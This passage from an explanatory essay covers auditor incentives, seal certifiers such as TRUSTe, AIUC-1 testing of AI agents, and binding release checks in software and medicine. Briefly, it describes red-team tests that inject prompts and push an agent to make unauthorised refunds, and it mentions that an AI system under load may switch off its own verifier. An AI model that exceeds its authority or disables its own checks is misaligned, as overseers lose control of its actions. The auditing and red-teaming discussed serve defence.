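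2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

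Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some factories under the usual system and found that many of the auditors' reports there were false. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them only just. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

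Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If the auditors passed every reading that really was within the limit, a reported pass was correct about 66% of the time under the usual system and about 92% under the reform.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one, so the reform did not work by attracting more honest auditors.

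Pollution was also lower at the factories under the reform, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. These factories also risked the harshest penalties if they were reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with fewer than 10% for pollution just over the limit. More accurate reports apparently changed factories' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

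### What may not carry over to software

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Without random assignment, factories would still want to hire an auditor whom back-checks had exposed as lenient. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may skip them, whoever made the assignment.

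Some of this should be easier to copy in software, where a second tester can put exactly the same questions to a stored version of an AI model without a site visit. Other checks are much harder to repeat. Two laboratories can measure the same chimney and expect similar numbers, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, with no instrument to settle it. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion could then reward caution or conformity.

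Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, with more offers to take part than the researchers needed. Its regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. The most advanced AI models have far fewer qualified evaluators, and a software buyer can usually only refuse to buy. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that its effects might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

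The underlying conflict seems to exist elsewhere too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### TRUSTe and the websites that wanted a seal

In Gujarat, the law decided which factories needed an audit. When a certificate is voluntary, the certifier's leniency also affects who applies. The company TRUSTe sold seals to websites that met its privacy requirements, and Microsoft and eBay displayed them. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular ones.

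He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. By Bayes' rule, a visitor who saw the seal should have cut their odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half.

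Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's standard differed from TRUSTe's. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The seal's limited scope may therefore explain part of the result, though Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also considered whether sites with more features had more ways to fail. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, those with the seal still did worse than those without it, though the difference was smaller.

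Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, in which an offer attracts the people or companies it suits least. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site may gain a lot. Suppose that 10% of sound sites and 30% of dubious ones apply for a seal. If the certifier accepts everyone, dubious sites are three times as likely as sound ones to have the seal. Even if the certifier never rejects a sound site, it must reject more than two-thirds of the dubious applicants before having a seal makes a site more likely to be sound.

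TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, because it earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from those it refused. It relied mainly on what sites said about themselves and on complaints from users. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at any site. Its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

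TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that about 12% of applicants did not earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result. A certifier can turn away 12% of applicants and still certify sites that are worse than average if its applicants are bad enough. The required changes may also have improved many sites, but a comparison with other sites at one moment cannot show that.

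Users probably kept trusting the seal after its quality fell. None of the 28 sites that had a seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, but 3.4% of the 1,554 sites that had one in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so a certifier's reputable early clients lend credibility to the worse ones that follow.

BBBOnLine's competing privacy seal required a more detailed evaluation and membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles complaints. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy. The sample was too small to establish that sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it, but the seal did not show TRUSTe's problem. However, the careful evaluation was slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates in all, and eventually closed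 the programme to new applicants.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against TRUSTe in November 2014, but on narrower grounds. TRUSTe's website said that it recertified every company each year. According to the FTC's complaint, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, so those companies displayed a seal that implied an annual check that had not taken place. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008.

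TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The order banned further misrepresentations about the certification process, with a penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation, so future false claims could cost TRUSTe much more than the past ones had. It did not require TRUSTe to adopt a stricter standard or change who paid it.

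### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. These are systems that take actions such as sending messages or issuing refunds, often without a person approving each step. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

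In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) describes the process from inside Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

1. AIUC and the vendor look for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and technical safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the vendor fix them.
3. AIUC tests the agent with realistic attacks. It looks for invented facts, leaked data, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools, and attempts prompt injections.
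4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

These tests are far more demanding than a vendor's self-assessment form. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that an agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts and that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, includes the example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. The vendor has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools and records each use, and a tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

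The process may also separate good vendors from bad ones, as Spence's model requires. Passing should cost more for a vendor whose agent leaks data, because that vendor has more to repair. If the repairs are real, customers get a better agent as well as a badge.

AIUC-1's weak points are in how its roles are divided. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor chooses the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. A vendor's listing on Amazon's AWS cloud marketplace mentions a rule that auditors may not also help clients prepare. But according to Sigman, AIUC itself helps the vendor prepare and then tests the result.

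Zeltser also warns that the vendor decides which agent to certify, and that the standard doesn't define what an agent is. A buyer therefore needs to know which agent, model version and tools the audit covered. The quarterly retests between annual audits help, but a vendor may change the underlying model the day after a retest. Documents alone can also be enough to meet some controls on safety and social harm.

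According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, certified companies receive a badge, which they can put in a website footer or sales material, and a full report with test results. A buyer who obtains and reads the report can use it as an outcome label. The badge shows that the agent passed, but not what it was tested on or how narrowly it passed.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often AIUC and its auditors refuse a certificate. Since June 2026, certified companies have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit. Its announcement describes how to add the mark but does not mention a list of refusals or withdrawn certificates. Sigman gives no failure rate either. A failure rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because vendors fix their agents before the final audit. It would help more to know how many agents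 failed a quarterly retest and how long each kept its badge afterwards.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggests that banks record whether each AI system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended or retired. Buyers would learn much more from a public registry with the same categories than from a list of passes.

TRUSTe's history is also a reason not to judge the certificate by its earliest holders. A better test would repeat Edelman's comparison by running the same attacks on certified and uncertified agents. Neither AIUC nor the vendors should choose the tester, and the tester should use attacks that the vendors have not prepared for.

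### Insurance as a cost of a false pass

AIUC's founders answer the charge of conflicting interests by arguing, in Zeltser's summary, that AIUC would suffer from losses on the agents it certifies because it also sells insurance on them. TRUSTe had no such exposure. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's Rune Kvist presented insurance as a third way of aligning incentives, besides regulation and voluntary promises by AI developers.

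In February 2026, the voice AI company ElevenLabs received the first insurance policy for an AI agent, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented facts. It resembles Grossman's warranty, except that an insurer makes the promise instead of the seller.

How strongly the insurance encourages strict checks depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a certifier earns a profit of $M$ from certifying and insuring an agent, before any claims. The agent is unsound and has a chance $q$ of causing an insured loss $L$ during the year, and the certifier bears a share $s$ of it. Passing the agent is still profitable if

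$$M > s\,q\,L.$$

With $M$ at $50,000, $q$ at 10% and $L$ at $2 million, the expected loss is $200,000. A certifier that bears all of it would lose money by passing the agent, but one that bears only 10% would still expect to gain $30,000. The certifier has a reason to refuse only if it bears more than a quarter of the loss. Traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, so AIUC's incentive depends on how its contracts divide the losses. The insurers that carry the rest have their own reason to demand good tests and could stop working with a certifier that sends them bad risks.

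An insurer can also accept a weak agent and charge a higher premium. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional article, says that AIUC bases its insurance prices on the audit. The premium could then be more informative than the badge, since two certified agents might have very different premiums. But customers could learn from the premium only if they saw it and knew the limits of the cover.

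Insurance also covers only some of the harm. A company that loses money because its agent invents a refund policy can make a claim. If a criminal uses the same agent to attack a stranger, the victim may never find out that the agent was involved. Insurance incentives should therefore be strongest for losses that customers notice and the policy covers, and weakest in the area AIUC-1 calls "society".

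Insurers need past claims to set prices, and AI agents have produced few so far. According to S&P Global, several large American insurers, including AIG, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI. Their reluctance could increase demand for specialised cover. It also suggests that experienced insurers are not confident they can tell good AI risks from bad ones.

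### Auditing the leading AI developers

An AIUC-1 audit examines how one company uses an agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would also look at models the developer uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. An audit this broad could examine questions that a system card usually doesn't answer, such as whether someone overrode a failing test.

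Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the developer is.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on the company's information, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point |
| 2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
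| 3 | Fewer assumptions than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Printing an audit's level beside its conclusion would give readers information that most badges omit. Even at level 2, a developer that wanted to deceive its auditors might succeed. A favourable level 1 audit is weaker evidence, because the auditors depend heavily on what the developer tells them. But a high level could easily become a misleading badge too, if customers took "level 3" to mean that a model was safer than one with a level 1 audit.

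To keep auditors independent, the proposal would also require them to disclose their financial ties to developers, and require staff to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to a model.

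| Question | Gujarat reform | AIUC-1 | Frontier AI auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The vendor | Open, with standard terms against shopping |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The vendor | Open, with a call to explore alternatives |
| Who checks the auditor? | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | AIUC, which accredits auditors | A new body that audits the auditors |
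| What does an inaccurate auditor lose? | Pay, and perhaps future work | Possibly its accreditation | Possibly its accreditation |

The proposal is less definite about payment than the Gujarat reform. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations do not commit to one. The paper's many contributors include staff of AIUC and of organisations that evaluate AI models, which could gain business if developers had to commission audits. These staff also know the practical obstacles better than most outsiders do. The paper states that contributing to it does not imply agreement with all of it.

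### Should evaluators need a licence?

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body that could withdraw accreditation and would work to government-approved standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

If the law required this accreditation, it would amount to a licence. A licence keeps out people who lack basic skills and gives those who hold one something to lose. It could also protect the first firms to get one from competition, and exclude unconventional researchers who are good at finding faults. Methods in this field change every few months, so an official list of qualifications may soon be out of date.

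The Gujarat trial shows that a licence is not enough to prevent false reports. The auditors who reported dirty factories as clean all had certificates from the regulator, which could withdraw them for false reporting. This threat had little effect while nobody routinely repeated their measurements. Many of the same firms became much more accurate once somebody did and the factories could no longer choose their auditors. Whether evaluators need a licence may matter less than whether anyone repeats a sample of their tests and can act on the result. But without a licence or accreditation to withdraw, a regulator has one fewer penalty for an evaluator it catches in a false report.

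### The case for letting the client pay

Despite the conflict of interest, a check that the client pays for may be the only thorough one available. AI developers have good reasons to keep model weights, security arrangements and unreleased products secret. They may show these to a firm hired under a strict contract, but not to a stranger. An independent tester with access only to the public product can avoid the conflict but still miss the most serious faults.

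Client-paid checks can also be quick. A vendor that wants an AIUC-1 certificate can agree on a date and expect to finish in a month or two, while applicants for BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal had to wait in a queue. For a new model that may be out of date within a year, a slow verdict can be of little use even if accurate.

Checkers also need time to build expertise. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that a financial auditor has to learn a client's books before doing useful work, so changing auditors often would be wasteful. They suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in such cases. AI developers have complicated internal systems, and an evaluator who has tested three earlier models may notice a change that a newcomer would miss.

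Reputation also provides some protection, because an evaluator that many developers and customers trust would lose a lot from one exposed false pass. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's usual system. But false reports were still common there overall, and they doubt that reputation is enough in markets with a few large firms either, given the recent history of American finance.

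The client's interests matter as much as who pays. A bank that hires testers to attack its systems will probably want them to find every weakness, because a false pass could cost it money. The Gujarat factories had no such reason to want accurate readings, since their neighbours bore most of the harm from the pollution. A vendor that wants a certificate mainly to close a sale is more like the factories, unless it also expects its product's errors to cost it money.

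Clients could also keep paying for audits without choosing the auditor. A group of large software buyers could require each vendor to pay a fixed fee into a common pool and accept whichever qualified auditor the pool assigned. Each assignment might last three years, which would give the auditor time to learn the product and prevent the vendor from dismissing a strict auditor after the first bad report. The buyers would have to set the fee high enough to cover real testing. They would also have to pay someone else to repeat a sample of the tests.

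## Building checks that can stop a release

Even an accurate verdict from an independent tester can't stop a release if the organisation is free to ignore it. Many software teams face this problem daily because they automatically test every code change and have to decide which failures should block it.

On GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together, a programmer proposes a change in a *pull request*. Software then tests the changed program or scans it for security faults, and reports each result as a *status check*. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a team can require a check to pass before anyone merges the change into a protected branch, such as the version of the code that customers use. If the same check is only advisory, a failure puts a red mark beside the change, but the programmer can still merge it.

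Besides being required, a check needs a threshold set in advance, a result tied to one version, a block on the release if the check does not run, a limit on reruns, a named person who may override it, and a later review of the overrides. If any of these is missing, people with a deadline can often get a bad release through without breaking a rule.

### Fixing the threshold and the scope

Many software tests have an obvious pass condition, because the program either gives the right answer or doesn't. When a test produces a score, somebody has to choose the passing threshold, and a person who already knows the score can set the threshold just below it.

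Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose in *MERCI Cards* that teams write down a minimum score for each aspect of quality before testing an AI system. They tried this on a system that drafts reports on sentencing statistics for public defenders in California. An AI judge gave the drafts 0.92 out of 1 on average, but only 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data. A minimum of 0.80 on every aspect would have failed the system despite its high average. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that they had not set any minimums in advance, contrary to their own proposal. They decided to revise the system instead of releasing it.

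A team also has to decide in advance whose scores count. Three human experts gave the same drafts 0.96 for stating the limits of the data. With a minimum of 0.80, the drafts would fail on that point if the AI judge's score had to pass on its own, but would pass if the team averaged it with the experts' scores.

Under pressure, a team may lower the threshold a little at a time. Suppose it requires tests to cover 80% of its code, and an urgent change brings coverage down to 79%. Lowering the threshold to 78% takes a minute and looks harmless, and so does the next reduction. The team can also keep the threshold but check less. If 20 of 1,000 tests fail, deleting those 20 raises the pass rate from 98% to 100%.

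A team can require somebody who isn't waiting for the release to approve any change to a threshold or test, and can apply the change only to later items. It can't ban these changes entirely, because some thresholds are wrong and some tests are broken.

### One result for one version

A pass should count only for the version of the code that was tested. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that a required check must pass on the latest commit, which is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. If a programmer commits even a one-line change after a pass, the check must pass again.

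For an article, the version checked should include the headline, which editors often rewrite last. For an AI product, it should include the standing instructions, which can change the result considerably, as they did for Claude Fable 5.1. Even a one-word edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Teams will be tempted to exempt small edits, especially if the check is slow, but a faster check of only the edited part is safer.

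The result must also come from the real checker. Anyone with write permission to a GitHub project can set the state of any status check, so a programmer could report a pass for a test that never ran. To prevent this, the team can require the result to come from one particular app.

### When the check does not run

A missing check result should normally block the release, since nobody knows whether the check would have passed. GitHub handles missing results differently depending on why the check did not run.

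| What happened | Effect on a required check |
|---|---|
| A filter or a note in the commit message skips the whole workflow | It stays pending and blocks the change |
| A condition skips one job in the workflow | It reports success and does not block |
| An earlier job fails, so a job that depends on it never starts | It may not block |

The last case is the most dangerous. Suppose a team requires a security scan that starts only after the program builds successfully, but forgets to require the build itself. If the build fails, GitHub skips the scan, and the programmer may be able to merge unscanned code. The team can avoid this by setting the scan to run whether or not the build succeeds.

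Counting a skipped job as a success is useful because a correction to the help pages should not have to wait for a test of the payment system. If every missing result blocks a change, some changes get stuck. In GitHub's example, a required build runs only when somebody changes files in one folder, so a change anywhere else waits for a result that never comes. It is better to decide beforehand which items a check does not apply to, and to block every other item that has no result.

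CircleCI runs automated tests for software teams. According to its *GitHub App Integration*, it no longer reports skipped jobs to GitHub through the app, because doing so could let people bypass required checks.

Heavy use can also stop a check from running. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, warn that an AI system close to its computing limit may switch off its verifier when load increases. Blocking releases whenever the check hasn't run keeps unchecked work from going out, but it also holds up sound work during an outage, as happened at Grokipedia, so the organisation needs a manual fallback procedure.

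### How many reruns to allow

Programmers often have good reason to rerun a failed test, because a network fault or an unreliable test can cause a failure when nothing is wrong with the code. They call a build *flaky* if it both passes and fails on the same code.

Ge and Zhang (2026) collected about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects for *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*. After they excluded reruns caused by GitHub's approval rules, 52,610 builds that developers had rerun remained, and 67.73% of these were flaky. In 10,406 cases, the outcome changed only after more than one rerun, and in extreme cases it took 20.

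Other services have similar problems. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a study of Travis CI, another testing service, in which nearly half of the builds restarted by developers passed. In a study of the OpenStack software project, 55% of code reviews involved repeated builds, and 42% of those changed a test result.

Developers are more likely to rerun builds they distrust, so these figures are not evidence that most failures are false alarms. Code that passes on a rerun may still have a real fault, because some faults appear only occasionally, such as when two parts of a program write to the same file at once. Unlimited reruns let such faults through and make any badge that depends on a pass less reliable.

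Forbidding reruns would be impractical, but a team could decide beforehand to run the check three times and accept the majority verdict. If a single run passes 95% of sound items and 30% of unsound ones, and errors in different runs are independent, the majority verdict passes 99% of sound items and 22% of unsound ones. Accepting an item that passed any of the three runs would let through 66% of the unsound items.

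But the extra runs take time. In Ge and Zhang's data, the median wait for a final result was two hours for builds that developers reran and two minutes for the others. A faster rule is to allow one rerun, keep both results, and require a named person to approve any further reruns.

### Who may override, and what they must write

The Chinese technology company Tencent makes it fairly hard to dismiss a warning. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses a code scanner as a gate during code review. A developer who thinks a warning is a false alarm must explain why in writing. A second reviewer then re-examines the code, and more senior reviewers take the cases that remain unclear.

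Many teams use a simpler method, an ignore list. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) explains that when a developer judges a warning false, they add its identifier to the list and the scanner stops flagging it. This saves time, but the override is permanent. A warning that was harmless when the developer dismissed it may become serious after somebody changes the surrounding code, so entries on the list should expire.

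Requiring a reason for overriding a check can also become a formality. Hospital software often warns doctors about a prescription and asks them to choose a reason if they go ahead. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drugs that interact badly. It found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight into why doctors overrode the warnings.

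A free-text reason for overriding an alert can be more useful than one chosen from a menu. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. The most common menu choice was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". The 98 written comments included more specific reasons that could help improve the alert, such as that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible for the treatment.

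The person who overrides a check should preferably not be the one whose work it is holding up, and they need time for the job. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites interviews and project records in which developers responded to substantially more of a scanner's findings when the project had its own security engineer or a similar specialist.

### Reviewing overrides afterwards

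When people keep overriding the same check, either they are careless or the check is bad. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time and the others about 75%.

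The worst alert was a prompt for doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action in 99% of cases. The expert panel that reviewed it found that it fired too early, when a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacists had finished their part, so stricter discipline would not have helped.

Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Nobody had changed the alert, but the hospital had recently ended universal masking for COVID-19. A threshold can become wrong even if nobody changes it.

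The panel traced four of the eight alerts with steadily high override rates to regulatory requirements. Staff overrode these four alerts between 86% and 96% of the time. A hospital may have to keep such an alert to satisfy a regulator, even though it rarely affects what staff do.

An override log contains only the items that failed, so it reveals false alarms but not false passes. Finding false passes requires rechecking a random sample of the items that passed. The log may also be deleted. GitHub archives the data from its checks after 400 days and deletes it ten days later, so a team that wants to compare several years has to keep its own copy. The team could also use the log to publish override rates.

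### When a binding check does harm

All these precautions can make matters worse if the check itself is poor, because a binding check forces people to act on its mistakes. Let $D$ be the cost of holding a sound item and $L$ the cost of releasing a faulty one. If an item that failed has a probability $q$ of being faulty, holding it costs $(1-q)D$ on average and releasing it costs $qL$. Holding is cheaper when

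$$q > \frac{D}{D+L}.$$

If a check catches 70% of faulty items and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, its value depends heavily on what share of items are faulty.

| Of 1,000 items | 20% are faulty | 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items that fail | 140 | 14 |
| Sound items that fail | 40 | 49 |
| Share of fails that are real | 78% | 22% |
| Blocking pays if $L$ is more than | 0.29 times $D$ | 3.5 times $D$ |

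If a wrong release does nine times as much harm as a wrong hold, the limit is 10%, and blocking is worthwhile whether 20% or 2% of items are faulty. If it does only twice as much harm, the limit is 33%, and blocking is worthwhile at the 20% fault rate but not at 2%. As a team's work improves, a larger share of the fails will be false alarms, so a gate that was once useful can become harmful. OpenAI's practice of tracking some evaluations before letting them block a launch makes sense for the same reason.

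An override lets a reviewer decide separately whether to release each item that fails the check, so the team doesn't have to hold or release them all. Suppose a wrong hold costs $100, a wrong release costs $200, and 63 items fail, of which 14 are faulty. Releasing all 63 costs $2,800, and holding them all costs $4,900. If a reviewer can settle each case correctly for $20, the total is only $1,260. But if a tired reviewer approves everything, the team pays for both the reviews and the 14 wrong releases. That comes to $4,060, which is more than it would have lost without the check.

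This calculation needs a price for each mistake. Abbas and colleagues add up the costs of running an AI system, retrying, human review, and any failures that can reasonably be priced. They leave out harms that can't be, such as a severe clinical error, and set a maximum probability for each instead. An organisation should not accept a higher risk of such a harm merely because delays are expensive.

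A trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 2006 and 2007 tested how strongly software should block a dangerous drug combination. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause bleeding when taken with a certain antibiotic. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that nearly 2,000 clinicians took part. Some faced a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless they certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The others had the usual system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

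The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But four patients received a needed drug late, and the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. None of the four was harmed. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block would so clearly work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

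The trial is good evidence that a block can stop people from clicking past a warning. But its main measure was whether clinicians reordered the drug, so it cannot establish whether patients were better off. Penn Medicine kept the pharmacist's call, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### How false alarms wear people down

Prescribers override most of the warnings they see. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the average override rate for drug-interaction alerts was 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. At one hospital, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 such alerts, of which doctors overrode 92%. It also found that override rates had stayed high for 20 years.

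A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are ignoring good advice. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, so at the low end nearly every override was reasonable. Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians also miss the ones that could prevent harm. Better-targeted alerts may avoid this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about common painkillers, based on how quickly each patient's genes let the body break the drugs down. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%.

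Nearly all of those overrides (845) were for patients with a record of taking such a painkiller before. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients and only 4% of the rest. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again, and the alert's rules could include that earlier tolerance. The comparison with drug-interaction alerts is loose, though, because the drugs and hospitals differed.

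Code scanners also raise many false alarms. More than two-thirds of the papers covered by *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* mention them as a problem for developers. In Du and colleagues' sample from Tencent's advertising software, 328 of 433 warnings (76%) were false. Each warning took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect, so the false ones alone would have taken 55 to 109 hours. Blocking releases on such warnings could still be worthwhile, since a missed bug would have to do only about three times as much harm as a wrongly held release.

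Developers at Microsoft told researchers that they would accept some missed faults in return for far fewer false alarms, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*. This is sensible if people would otherwise stop reading the warnings. A check that catches 90% of faults leads to fewer repairs than one that catches 60% if people read only half of the first check's warnings and all of the second's.

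AI may reduce the need for this trade. Du and colleagues tested methods that combine a language model with conventional code analysis, and the best removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real warnings. That would leave about 7 to 20 of the 328 false alarms. The methods they tested cost between about 0.1 and 12 cents per warning. The sample covered only three common types of bug. Such a filter can also remove real warnings before reviewers see them, so a team that uses one should have people check some of the warnings it discards.

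### Der Spiegel's fact-checking tool

The German news magazine Der Spiegel has used AI to decide where human checkers should look. Its fact-checking department is among the largest in the world. Digiday cites a 2008 University of Hamburg paper that counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue. But Der Spiegel publishes too many articles a day for the department to check them all.

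The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes an experimental tool to help with this, still in beta when the association presented it in November 2024. Fact-checkers paste in an article, which the tool is designed to process in four steps.

1. An AI model picks out factual statements, such as names, dates, places and specific claims.
2. AI agents compare each statement with the model's own knowledge and with web pages.
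3. The tool gives each statement a confidence score and flags those with low scores.
4. Fact-checkers investigate the flagged statements.

The design uses people's time well if the scores are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are false, and the tool flags 150 statements, including 40 of the false ones. The fact-checkers read 15% of the statements and can find 80% of the errors. The other ten errors are among the 850 statements that nobody reads. The department would have to check a random sample of those to estimate how many errors the tool misses.

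The second step is probably the weakest. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that models relying only on their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in a fact-checking test, where 1 is perfect. They did better when given selected evidence, and Der Spiegel has plenty to draw on. Its AI director, Ole Reissmann, says in *Meet the AI leaders* (Nicoud, 2024) that 90% of the articles in its press archive are not on the open web. The association's account mentions plans to let the tool search this archive.

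The tool as described is advisory. It sends doubtful statements to a person, but no stated rule stops an article if that person runs out of time. The German technology site heise online has a similar arrangement. InterRed (2026), which sells the underlying software, says that editors there press a button to get warnings about incorrect statements and missing sources. An editor in a hurry could presumably skip the check.

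### A gate for a newsroom

A newsroom could let some of these checks block publication without letting software judge the whole article. Quotations and names are good candidates because the reporter can supply the source and the software only has to compare the article with it. An AI checker will raise more false alarms about interpretation, which requires judgement. The regional news site with the article on water prices might use the following rules.

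| Part of the article | What the software checks | If it fails or does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Do the words and the speaker match an attached recording, transcript, email or note? | The article waits |
| Names and job titles | Do they match an official page or an attached document? | The article waits |
| Figures | Do they match the document that the article cites? | Advisory at first, binding later if false alarms are rare |
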